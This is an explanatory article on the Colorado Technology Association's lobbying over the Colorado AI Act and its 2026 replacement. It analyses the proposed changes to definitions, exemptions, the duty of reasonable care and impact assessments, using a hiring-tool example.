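# The Colorado Technology Association's positions on the Colorado AI Act's duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination

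## The association, the 2024 law and the course of the dispute

The Colorado Technology Association (CTA) is a trade body for technology companies in Colorado. In May 2024 the state enacted Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act (the 2024 Act), a first-in-the-nation law on AI systems used to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. CTA spent the next two years trying to change it. The 2024 Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

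### The association and its members

The Colorado Technology Association (CTA) has more than 400 members and lists Google, Comcast, Bank of America and United Airlines among its investors. Its stated mission is to be the "voice and champion for technology companies of all sizes". A bank or an airline is more likely to buy an AI hiring or lending tool than to sell one, so CTA had backers among both developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, which use them. That distinction recurs throughout the dispute. The Colorado Technology Association's *Board of Directors* shows a similar mix, listing an executive of the electronics company Arrow, law-firm partners and the chief technology officer of a school district.

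Brittany Morris Saunders became CTA's president after running community affairs at Amazon, as BizWest's *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO* (2023) reported. She also served on the state's 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which began meeting in August 2024 to consider changes to the 2024 Act.

The Consumer Technology Association, a separate national lobby group with the same initials, also worked on the Colorado law. One of its demands is easy to attribute to the Colorado Technology Association by mistake.

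### What the 2024 Act required

The central duty in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers, defined as all Colorado residents, from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and is based on a protected trait such as age, race, sex or disability.

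The duty applied only to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service. A substantial factor is an AI-generated factor that assists in the decision and can alter its outcome. This is a fairly low bar, because the system need not make the decision itself and nobody has to show that its output changed the result in a particular case.

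A company with 200 employees might use a vendor's tool to rank job applicants. A recruiter reads only the top ten applications and chooses whom to interview, so the other applicants are eliminated without anyone reviewing them. Under the 2024 Act, the vendor is the developer and the company is the deployer. The tool is a high-risk system because hiring is a consequential decision, and the ranking assists in that decision and can alter who gets the job.

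The law would have required the vendor to give the company documentation on the tool's training data, its limitations and how the vendor had tested it for discrimination, and to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold. If the vendor discovered that the tool had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

The company needed a risk management program and a yearly impact assessment, which is a written review of a system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. Another assessment was due within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. The company also had to check once a year that the tool was not discriminating, describe its systems on its website, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees was exempt from the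 program, the assessments and the website statement if it met certain other conditions, but one with 200 employees was too large to qualify.

Applicants would have received a notice before the decision. Rejected applicants would also have received the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it but could still bring any claims available under other laws. In an enforcement case, a business that had met the Act's requirements and the attorney general's rules would benefit from a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court would have to accept that the business had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

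### From the first bill to the December 2024 draft

CTA sought amendments to the bill and never opposed it outright. Jon Nordmark of the software firm Iterate.ai and Patrick Geselbracht of the consultancy Slalom testified for the association at a House committee hearing on May 4, 2024, four days before the bill passed the House. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists both as testifying "to amend". Other business groups went further. Modugno (2024), in *SB24-205 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, opposed the bill on behalf of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce in April, and did so again at the May hearing. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, also opposed the bill.

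An "amend" position can mean very different things, though. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Technology Alliance Meets During Final Weeks of Session* (2024) also records an "amend" position, but the Chamber's members wanted to turn the bill into a task force, which would have removed all of its compliance duties. CTA's testimony shows that the association didn't simply oppose the bill, but not how much of it the association would have kept.

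Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations", according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, and urged lawmakers to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. A month later, Polis, Attorney General Weiser and Rodriguez, the bill's Senate sponsor, promised in a joint letter to work with industry and others on changes (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). From then on, the dispute was about how to rewrite the law, and business groups could cite the letter in support of changes.

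That argument first took place in the task force, chaired by the sponsor, Robert Rodriguez. The business members included Morris Saunders, Nordmark, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a multistate technology lobby group. Nordmark's membership in the Colorado Technology Association gave the association a second ally on the task force. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado were on the other side.

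On December 20, 2024, the task force heard from both sides in turn. The Colorado Technology Association (CTA), TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce brought a 17-page table of amendments, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). This December 2024 draft is the fullest statement of what the three groups wanted. It goes through the 2024 Act section by section, with proposed wording in one column and reasons in the next. It would have moved the Act's start date from February 1, 2026 to February 1, 2027.

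Mark Champoux, a partner at the law firm Davis Graham and a former senior official at the US Department of Justice, presented the proposals. His slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), open with the June promise from the governor, the attorney general and the senator. They then list the main requests: tighter definitions, a right to cure (a period in which a business can fix an alleged violation before the attorney general may sue), disclosure to the attorney general only when there is reasonable cause to investigate, an end to mandatory self-reporting, and a channel for complaints to the attorney general in place of the consumer's appeal.

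Scherer and Gedye spoke next, for the other side. Their organizations belonged to the public interest coalition, which was made up of 13 civil rights, labor and consumer groups. In a joint letter that the Consumer Federation of America (2024) published that month, the coalition welcomed the 2024 Act and asked the task force to strengthen it.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the disputed points by how close the two sides were to agreement, without choosing between them. Agreement seemed within reach on which decisions count as consequential and on the timing of impact assessments. Members found firm disagreement on the duty of care, the right to cure, the consumer's appeal, the small-business exemption and the meaning of "substantial factor", and made no substantive recommendation on those issues. They included most of what CTA and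 its partners cared about.

### A failed rewrite and a delay

CTA continued the campaign in 2025 with the same two partners. On April 1, all three hosted the Colorado Technology Association's *AI Tech Affairs Briefing* (2025), with Champoux as speaker. The invitation warned that the 2024 Act "could stifle innovation and increase compliance burdens".

Senate Bill 25-318, that spring's attempt to rewrite the law, would have delayed most of it until January 1, 2027, according to IAPP's *Colorado considers re-forging AI guardrails*, which also quotes Scherer's complaint that "industry got nearly all of the changes it wanted". If Scherer was right, CTA had reason to like the bill, but the April invitation doesn't show whether it did. The invitation concerned the 2024 Act and called for "necessary improvements" without endorsing a particular text. Attorney General Phil Weiser was unconvinced that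 the rewrite would work, and in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025) he asked legislators to delay the law for a year and keep talking. The Senate postponed the bill indefinitely that May, according to an article on longform.social, and the original start date stood.

Polis called a special session in August 2025, and Rodriguez introduced another rewrite of the law, Senate Bill 25B-004. On August 21, Morris Saunders again testified in favor of amending the bill, as did Adams Price, a CTA board member. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists some two dozen witnesses in support, including the AFL-CIO, which had opposed the original in 2024. TechNet and the Colorado Chamber joined CTA in asking for changes. The committee passed the bill by four votes to three. Talks then broke down over who should be liable for a discriminatory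 system, and the legislature used the bill only to move the law's start date to June 30, 2026.

On August 20 the Consumer Technology Association (2025), a national group, wrote to Rodriguez urging a delay "until at least 2027", a demand since misattributed to the Colorado association. The Colorado association had also asked for a 2027 start, but as one item in a long list of amendments in the December 2024 draft. The national group wanted the special session to pass a delay, and its letter rejected the rewrite then on offer.

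### The working group and the 2026 Act

For the third attempt, Polis followed the Colorado Chamber's recommendation and convened a smaller body, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group. Westword reported that the group's meetings were not fully public. Its members included CTA, the Chamber, the ACLU of Colorado and the Community Economic Defense Project, a consumer group. The working group published a proposed bill on March 17, 2026.

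Polis called the agreement unanimous, which was true in a limited sense. Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member had voted for the framework with "targeted revisions", but that the members did not all want the same ones. Morris Saunders said that CTA had voted yes with changes in mind. Because nearly every member gave a qualified yes, CTA's vote does not show that it was unusually supportive or reluctant.

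Legislators introduced the 2026 Act on May 1, following the working group's draft almost word for word. At the first hearing, on May 5, CTA moved from "amend" to support for the first time. Morris Saunders and Annette Quintana, who runs the technology firm Istonish, testified for the association in favor of the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The ACLU of Colorado also supported the bill. Furman, for the Colorado Chamber, still asked for amendments, and Consumer Reports sought amendments in the opposite direction.

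The House then passed the bill 57 to 6 and the Senate passed it 34 to 1 (The Colorado Sun, 2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The bill drops much of the 2024 Act's paperwork. Instead, it requires notices to consumers and gives people who receive an adverse decision a chance to correct false data and ask for human review. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), its term for technology that processes personal data to produce outputs used in decisions about individuals.

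Kim Brown Wilmsen, the Arrow executive who chaired CTA's board, gave the association's view of the bill in The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. "It's more workable than 205," she said, adding that it better reflected the difference between developers and deployers and focused on consequential decisions. Her praise was relative to the 2024 Act, and supporting the bill was the surest way to get rid of that Act. The Act would otherwise have been due to start seven weeks later, although Weiser had agreed not to enforce it for the time being because of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI.

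Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO weighed the bill in a similar way but was more pessimistic. He told a House committee that the bill might be the best available, but that it did not properly protect workers and should not be a model for other states.

After the bill passed, the dispute moved to the attorney general's office, which writes the detailed rules. The office's interim draft of October 6, 2026 kept the January 1 start date. In response, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

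### How far the joint draft gives CTA's own view

The December 2024 draft probably represents CTA's position at that date. CTA's name comes first on the title page. Champoux was CTA's own adviser on AI legislation, and his slides describe him as appearing for CTA "and its partners". The three groups also took the same "amend" position at the hearings of May 2024 and August 2025, so there is no sign that CTA disliked the program it had signed.

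Joint drafts are compromises, and these three groups did not always act together. The American Financial Services Association (2024) listed TechNet, but not CTA, among the trade groups that wrote to Polis about the bill in May 2024. By May 2026 CTA supported a bill that the Chamber wanted to amend. Each proposal in the draft is best credited to all three groups, because there is little basis for guessing which of them wrote it. An exemption for lenders, for example, need not have come from the Chamber, since Bank of America and the agricultural lender CoBank are also CTA investors.

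The whole draft is also marked "subject to further changes". Champoux's slides list the definition of "substantial factor", the exceptions for small businesses, and how much developers must tell deployers about uses beyond those intended or contracted for as still under review. The right to cure and the end of self-reporting are not on that list, so it is reasonable to treat them as firmer CTA positions. Even these were opening requests in a negotiation. The draft proposed sending consumers' complaints to the attorney general instead of giving consumers human review, but CTA later backed a law that provides that review.

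In plain text, the draft does not distinguish between existing law, new wording and deletions, so a reader has to work out what the groups wanted to strike by comparing it with the enacted bill and the column of reasons. For example, the deployer's duty to report discrimination to the attorney general appears in the draft exactly as in the 2024 Act. But the note beside it calls such a duty potentially "legally problematic", and the slides list its removal, so it is safe to infer that the groups wanted to delete it.

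## Which decisions, systems and businesses the law should cover

The 2024 Act's definitions determined which companies had to comply with most of its other requirements. A company whose hiring tool did not meet the definition of a "high-risk AI system" did not have to write an impact assessment or hear appeals from rejected applicants. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce therefore began the December 2024 draft with the definitions. They usually justified a change by saying that the existing wording was vague and left businesses unsure whether the law applied to them.

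### The proposed definitions

| Term | 2024 Act | December 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait | A violation of state or federal anti-discrimination law |
| Consequential decision: work | Employment or an employment opportunity | The same, but only where the decision significantly affects hiring, promotion, termination or pay |
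| Consequential decision: education | Enrollment or an education opportunity | Access, admission or enrollment at an educational institution |
| Consequential decision: housing | Housing | Buying or renting a primary residence |
| Exclusions from "high-risk AI system" | Narrow procedural tasks, detection of patterns in past decisions, and 18 listed technologies | Also preparatory tasks, improving the result of a completed human activity, and several more technologies, including "other internal business operations tools" |
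| Substantial factor | An AI-generated factor that assists in a decision and can alter its outcome | Pending further review |

Some of the deletions in the table are inferences from the enacted bill.

The groups objected to the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact", which they called potentially vague, and wanted the Act's definition of discrimination to match existing statutes. This might have changed little in practice, since the 2024 Act also required the treatment or impact to be unlawful. But the Act did not specify which law had to make it unlawful, so someone could have argued that it covered statistical disparities that no other statute prohibited. The new wording would have ruled out that argument, though it also widened the definition in one respect by adding citizenship status to the list of protected traits. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force thought that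 agreement on this definition might depend on the harder question of what developers and deployers should have to do to prevent discrimination.

The changes to "consequential decision" would have removed whole categories of decisions from the law. Under the 2024 Act, an employer that used AI to assign shifts or choose staff for training could have been making a decision about an "employment opportunity". The draft would have covered that decision only if it also affected promotion, pay or another listed outcome. It would also have excluded decisions about second homes. The draft has an extra "or" just before insurance, which makes sense only if insurance was meant to be the last item on the list, so the groups may also have wanted to remove legal services.

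The 2024 Act had two kinds of exclusion. One depended on a system's intended use, so a system intended only for a narrow procedural task was not high-risk. The other excluded listed technologies, such as spreadsheets and spam filters, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The groups added preparatory tasks to the first kind, which had no such condition, and internal business operations tools to the second. If the condition stayed, the second addition would have changed very little, since any business tool that was a substantial factor in a hiring decision would still have been high-risk. The groups probably meant to keep the condition, because the draft reprints it and the reasons beside it mention only additional technologies.

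They also proposed to define a developer as a business that builds or substantially modifies a *high-risk* system, whereas the 2024 Act's definition covered any AI system. The groups presented this as a clarification, but it would have exempted some companies from the Act's duty to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system. That duty applied to developers and deployers whether or not the system was high-risk. A company that made only an ordinary customer-service chatbot would have been neither a developer nor a deployer under the draft's definitions, so the duty would no longer have applied to it.

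"Substantial factor" was the most important definition, and the groups had no settled proposal for it. The draft's version adds no words to the 2024 Act's, so any change the groups had in mind at that point would have been a deletion.

### The hiring tool under both versions

In the earlier example, a company's recruiter reads only the ten applications that a vendor's tool ranks highest. The tool was high-risk under the 2024 Act, and no exclusion clearly applied to it.

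The draft's narrower list of employment decisions would still have covered the tool because it included hiring. The exclusion for preparatory tasks might have exempted it, since the vendor could have argued that the software only sorted applications before the recruiter assessed them. That argument poorly describes what happened to applicants ranked below tenth, whom nobody assessed. But the exclusion depended on what the system was intended to do, and the vendor writes the statement of intended uses.

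The exclusion for improving a completed human activity fits this case badly, because the ranking comes before the recruiter's work. It would fit better if the recruiter scored every application first and the software then adjusted the scores. A hiring tool is arguably one of the "internal business operations tools", but it would have been excluded on that ground only if the groups meant to remove the condition about substantial factors.

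### The coalition's reply

The public interest coalition supported the 2024 Act's broad definition of covered systems but would have preferred a broader one. In its presentation to the task force, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, the coalition argued that a narrower test would "eviscerate" the law. In the heading, it opposed a "controlling factor" test, which is not in the December 2024 draft, and any narrower definition of "substantial factor".

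People often do not know when a company has used an automated system to judge them. The coalition said companies have reasons to keep it that way, because such systems are unpopular, disclosure invites regulators, and a tool that works badly is embarrassing. If the law covered only tools that dominate a decision, the coalition argued, an employer could say that the software's score was one factor among many and that a manager had the final word, even if the manager approved whatever the software recommended. The employer could then decide that it was exempt and disclose nothing, so nobody outside the company would know there was a decision to challenge.

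The coalition's evidence came from New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to publish yearly bias audits and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that effectively replace human judgment or dominate the decision. The coalition told the task force that companies had "almost totally ignored it", relying on *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. For that paper, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice.

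Those numbers are very low, but Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, and the researchers couldn't tell which. They called this "null compliance". Their study is good evidence that a narrow test makes violations hard to detect, but weaker evidence that employers ignored the law. The coalition also blamed weak enforcement in New York, so the definition can't explain the whole result.

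Companies would have had to judge their own coverage even under the 2024 Act's broad definition. Each would have had to decide whether its tool assisted in a decision and could alter the outcome, though it would have had fewer plausible reasons to conclude that it was not covered.

The coalition warned that its members would propose broader definitions if the task force reopened the existing one. Their proposals would include the test in a Texas bill that covered any factor meant to be considered "solely or with other criteria". This may be partly why the task force could not agree on "substantial factor", since one side wanted a broader definition and the other a narrower one.

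### Small businesses

The 2024 Act's exemption for small deployers was narrower than the figure of 50 employees suggests. The Colorado General Assembly attached several conditions, which a deployer had to meet for as long as it used the system:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees and did not train the system on its own data.
- It used the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed, and any continued learning relied on other people's data.
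- It gave consumers any suitable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

A property manager with 30 employees could have used a tenant-screening tool as sold without writing an impact assessment. If it had trained the tool on its own records of late rent, it would have lost that exemption. Either way, it would have had to use reasonable care, notify applicants and hear their appeals. Developers had no exemption, however small they were.

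The December 2024 draft contains no proposal on business size, which the groups were still reviewing. Champoux's slides give no threshold either, so there is no figure to attribute to CTA. At the task force's final hearing, some members wanted to extend the exemption to developers, while others warned that this could undermine accountability, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. The extension would have mattered a good deal to CTA's smaller members, since a software start-up with ten employees is more likely to be selling a hiring tool than using one.

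The coalition thought the exemption was already too generous. It said that 50 employees was far above the thresholds in other civil rights, labor and consumer protection laws, and that a small company should not qualify if it used AI to judge large numbers of people. The comparison with other laws is a little unfair. The federal ban on job discrimination, for example, doesn't apply at all to businesses with fewer than 15 employees, whereas the 2024 Act excused small deployers only from certain paperwork. The point about numbers of people is stronger, because headcount is a poor guide to the harm a company could do. A lender with 20 employees can use software to reject thousands of applicants.

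The task force could not agree whether to keep, shrink or expand the exemption. Senate Bill 25-318, which failed in spring 2025, would have rewritten the law and given small firms a later start date.

### Lenders and their suppliers

The 2024 Act already treated banks and credit unions as fully compliant if a regulator examined them under rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the Act's. Those rules also had to require regular audits for discrimination and action to reduce it.

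CTA and its partners wanted to extend this treatment to banks' service providers. They argued that federal regulators and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, already governed the models used in finance, and that the companies building those models for banks should receive the same treatment.

Another clause in the draft went much further. It would have exempted any creditor subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act from the whole Colorado law, even if the federal rules were less strict. Because the clause exempted the business itself, not just its lending, a bank could apparently have used a hiring tool without complying. The groups' only stated reason was that the clause "provides clarity" about who was outside the law, which is a thin justification for an exemption this broad.

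### What the 2026 Act covers

The 2026 Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, replaced the "substantial factor" test. It covers automated systems used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. A system's output must be a non-de minimis (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, which includes "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made. The Act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

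This is somewhat narrower than the 2024 test, which required only that the output *could* alter the outcome. The result for the hiring tool is the same, though, because ranking is on the list.

The 2026 Act includes a more limited version of CTA's idea of excluding preparatory work. The law doesn't cover software that only summarizes or organizes applications for a human reader, but it does cover software that produces a score or ranking that materially influences the decision. A vendor can no longer avoid the law by describing its ranking as preparation. The Act also excludes routine scheduling and workflow management, but only where they do not materially influence access, pay or the other covered outcomes. Many shift-assignment tools would probably qualify for this exclusion.

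The law covers decisions about education, employment, residential property in Colorado, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. It no longer covers legal services. Employment decisions must involve an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, which probably excludes independent contractors, but the law does not use CTA's list of hiring, promotion, termination and pay. Housing means the lease or purchase of residential property, which need not be a primary residence. That wording was already in the framework of the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), of which CTA was a member.

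The 2026 Act does not define algorithmic discrimination. It leaves what counts as discrimination to existing law, which is close to what CTA had asked for.

It also has no exemption based on headcount. A business with 30 employees must give the same notices as one with 3,000. Neither has to write impact assessments, which the old exemption would have spared the smaller business. Size may still affect whether a deployer must offer human review, which is required only where commercially reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, list a deployer's size and capacity among the factors to weigh.

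Lenders did worse than under the 2024 Act. Banks lost their exemption, and the broad exemption for creditors was not enacted. Creditors can use the notice they already send under federal law only if it also meets Colorado's requirements. Insurers and health-care organizations kept substantial exemptions, but not for their employment decisions.

In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the new law as narrower than its predecessor. The test for covered systems and the list of decisions are narrower, but small deployers and banks lost protections they had before. The new law also protects people who live outside Colorado if a business in Colorado is judging their access to an opportunity in the state, whereas the 2024 Act protected only residents.

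### The draft rule on material influence

The 2026 Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions and examples. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft offered two possible standards, each with a rebuttable presumption. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that the interim draft of October 6 adopted the second. That standard presumes material influence when an output concerns the individual, the decision-maker has reviewed it, and it is consistent with the final decision. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information or that it consistently applied a hard cut-off.

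Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a careful reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons, and this will happen more often the more accurate the software is. This is a fair criticism of the trigger, but a careful reviewer is also best placed to rebut the presumption, so in practice the company needs to keep a record of the review. In the hiring example, the company would struggle to produce such a record for anyone ranked below tenth, because nobody read those applications.

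Other business groups objected to the statute's threshold. CCIA (2026), a trade body for computer and communications companies, contrasted it with California's rules, which apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It asked for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output. This presumption would bring Colorado's law close to the New York test that the coalition had warned about.

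The attorney general's presumption partly addresses that warning, because it places the burden of proof on the company, which knows how it made the decision. But the presumption can help only after someone starts asking questions. A company that wrongly concludes that its tool has no material influence will send no notices, and the applicants it rejects may never learn they had anything to complain about.

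## Care, impact assessments and liability: dividing duties between developers and deployers

Much of the 2024 Act's paperwork, including the impact assessments, served to show that a business had met its duty of reasonable care. The December 2024 draft kept the duty but would have made it easier to satisfy, with less paperwork.

### From a presumption to a guarantee

The Act did not define reasonable care. In ordinary negligence law the phrase means the care that a sensible person would take in the same position, and a court decides afterwards whether the defendant took it. The Colorado General Assembly made the result more predictable by adding the rebuttable presumption. In a case about the hiring tool, it would have worked like this:

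1. The attorney general sues the employer for failing to use reasonable care to protect applicants.
2. The employer shows that it ran a risk management program, completed its impact assessments, sent its notices and followed the attorney general's rules.
3. The court must now presume that the employer used reasonable care.
4. The attorney general can answer with evidence of carelessness. Perhaps the recruiter complained several times that the tool seemed to reject older applicants, and nobody looked into it.
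5. If the evidence is strong enough, the presumption falls away and the state can win. The Act did not say how strong it had to be.

The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce proposed that a compliant business "shall be deemed to have used reasonable care". They described this as a clarification, but the label beside it, "Remove rebuttable presumption", is more accurate. For example, once an employer had proved its compliance, a recruiter's complaints would no longer have mattered in deciding whether the employer had used reasonable care.

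There is a reasonable case for this change, because under a presumption a business can do everything the legislature listed and still lose if a court thinks it should have done more. But the change would have made it very important for the list to be complete, since the attorney general could not have claimed a lack of care over anything it left out.

The attorney general could still have won against a business with complete paperwork, but only by showing that the paperwork did not comply. A deployer's risk program had to be reasonable for its size and for the systems it used, so a copied template might have failed. The attorney general's best argument would have concerned the yearly review for discrimination, since a review that missed an obvious pattern arguably did not meet the Act's requirement. But the groups probably wanted to delete the review requirement. The draft omits many provisions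 that it left unchanged, yet it reprints the review clause with no new wording, and in the note beside it the groups object to regular assessments of systems that have not changed.

Developers would have been even safer, because most of their specific duties were to describe things. A vendor had to document how it had evaluated its tool for discrimination, but no separate clause required it to evaluate the tool well. If a vendor tested its tool on 50 résumés and accurately told its customers so, the attorney general could have argued under the 2024 Act that such a small test was careless, whereas under the draft the accurate description would have helped establish that the vendor had been careful.

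The attorney general might also have argued that to be "deemed" careful, a business had to comply with the whole section, including the duty of care itself, so a careless business wouldn't qualify. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because it would have made the new wording pointless.

### What developers should have to know

The 2024 Act covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. The groups wanted to remove "reasonably foreseeable" throughout the developers' section, limiting developers' duties to known risks. They argued that the existing law required developers to predict how customers would use their systems.

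That was only partly true. The developer's duty of care already covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so the draft's limit was not new. But the documentation duties did require prediction, since a developer had to describe reasonably foreseeable uses and what it had done about risks from reasonably foreseeable deployment.

The proposed deletion also went further than the complaint, because a vendor can overlook a risk even in the use for which it sold its product. A ranking tool trained on past hiring decisions might penalize gaps in employment, and so rank women who had taken time off to raise children below similar men. A vendor that never compared its rankings by sex would not know this, though a competent one would have foreseen it. A "known risk" standard therefore gives vendors a reason not to test for such risks. A court might treat deliberate ignorance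 as knowledge, but the draft did not define "known".

The change would also have left deployers, such as employers, having to assess risks that developers no longer had to tell them about. The note beside the deployers' duty of care says it should match the developers' version, so the groups probably wanted to limit that duty to known risks too. But they did not change the clause requiring impact assessments to analyze reasonably foreseeable risks.

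The groups made a similar change to the definition of an intentional and substantial modification. The 2024 Act defined it as a deliberate change to a system that created any new reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, while the draft required that the modification materially increase the *known* risk. The definition mattered because a deployer that substantially modified a system also took on a developer's duties, and because a modification triggered a new impact assessment.

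By retraining the hiring tool on its own records, the employer might have introduced a bias from its past decisions. That foreseeable risk could have been enough to make the employer a developer under the 2024 Act, but under the draft the employer would have become one only if the retraining materially increased an already known risk. The 2024 Act did exclude some changes that resulted from a system's continued learning, if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation included them.

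The draft would also have reduced the documentation that developers had to give deployers. The groups called some of the requirements vague and "arguably redundant", but the draft adds nothing to the Act's main list, so a reader has to infer which items they meant to delete. The most likely are two catch-all items: all other information that a deployer needed to comply, and any additional documentation reasonably necessary to understand the system's outputs and monitor them for discrimination. These items are vague, as the groups said, but they would also have helped an employer that needed information the legislature had not thought to list.

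Two other proposed changes would have mattered less. The groups wanted to remove a reference to dataset cards, which describe the data used to build a system, because disclosing them might reveal trade secrets, although developers could already withhold trade secrets. The groups also wanted Colorado to accept reasonably similar documents prepared under another law, as the 2024 Act already did for impact assessments.

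### Impact assessments and risk programs

Under the draft, deployers would not have had to complete more than one impact assessment a year, even after a substantial modification. If the employer assessed its hiring tool in January and the vendor substantially modified it in March, the employer could apparently have kept using it to rank applicants until the following January before assessing it again, instead of having to do so within 90 days.

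The groups may also have wanted to drop the routine yearly assessment. In their note, they call it "unnecessarily burdensome" to reassess a system that has not materially changed, and a cap alone would not have solved that problem. If they meant to delete the words "at least annually", a deployer would have had to assess an unmodified tool only once. This is risky because a tool can start to discriminate without a change to its software, for example if the employer begins recruiting from a different group of people.

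The proposed change to the content was minor. Deployers would have given a "high level summary" of a system's input data and outputs instead of the description the Act required.

The groups had a more serious objection to the Act's retention rule, which required a deployer to keep its latest assessment, all earlier ones and the related records for at least three years after the system's final deployment. They argued that companies constantly upgrade their software, so nobody can say when the final deployment occurs, and a company might have to keep records for a very long time. They proposed three years from the completion of the assessment. An extra "and" in the draft suggests that they also wanted to drop the earlier assessments from the list.

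The Colorado Technology Association's objection to "final deployment" is fair, but its proposed fix would have let deployers discard useful evidence. An employer that used the same tool from 2027 to 2035 could have discarded its first assessment in 2030. Someone investigating a 2034 complaint could not then have checked whether the employer had known about the problem from the start.

The draft also gave more weight to two sets of guidance on managing AI risks: the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. The 2024 Act used both as benchmarks for judging whether a deployer's risk program was reasonable. The Act also gave a defense to a business that found and fixed a violation itself and otherwise complied with a recognized framework,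 but the business had to prove it qualified.

The draft would have presumed that a system met the related requirements for deployers if it conformed to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework, "or parts thereof". That last phrase is troubling because a business might have followed only the easier parts. The new presumption also did not require the framework to be as strict as the Act.

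This proposal would have been especially powerful combined with the "deemed" clause. By following a framework, an employer could have gained a presumption that it had met some of the Act's requirements. If it met the rest, the court would have had to find that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general's best chance would have been to challenge the employer's compliance with the framework, which is a different question from whether the employer treated applicants fairly.

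### Replies from the coalition and the attorney general

The public interest coalition thought even the original duty of care was too weak. In its *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* presentation, it argued that American law prohibits discrimination "regardless of whether 'care' was taken to prevent it", and that the Act should prohibit the sale or use of discriminatory AI decision systems. The coalition said a duty of care signaled that software would face a laxer standard than people, even though one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions.

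The coalition was right that many discrimination claims do not require intent, though some do. Its worry about a laxer standard is less convincing for employers, because the presumption of reasonable care applied only to enforcement by the attorney general and would not have protected a careful employer from an applicant's claim under other laws. The coalition's proposal would have affected vendors more, because they do not make hiring decisions and may fall outside laws written for employers.

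The coalition also wanted broader impact assessments. Companies would have had to test whether a tool measured what it was supposed to measure, known as validity, and whether it might violate consumer protection, labor or privacy law. A hiring tool that rejected people at random might not discriminate against any protected group, but it would fail the validity test.

In May 2025 testimony on Senate Bill 25-318, that spring's attempt to rewrite the act, Attorney General Phil Weiser argued that the duty to write impact assessments belonged more logically with developers than with deployers, since developers create products for expected uses that could lead to discrimination. He suggested that, as a first step, deployers might only have to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions. He said that many kinds of organizations deploy AI, that many were unprepared to assess it, and that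 policing them all would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He also wanted to exempt start-ups from the assessments.

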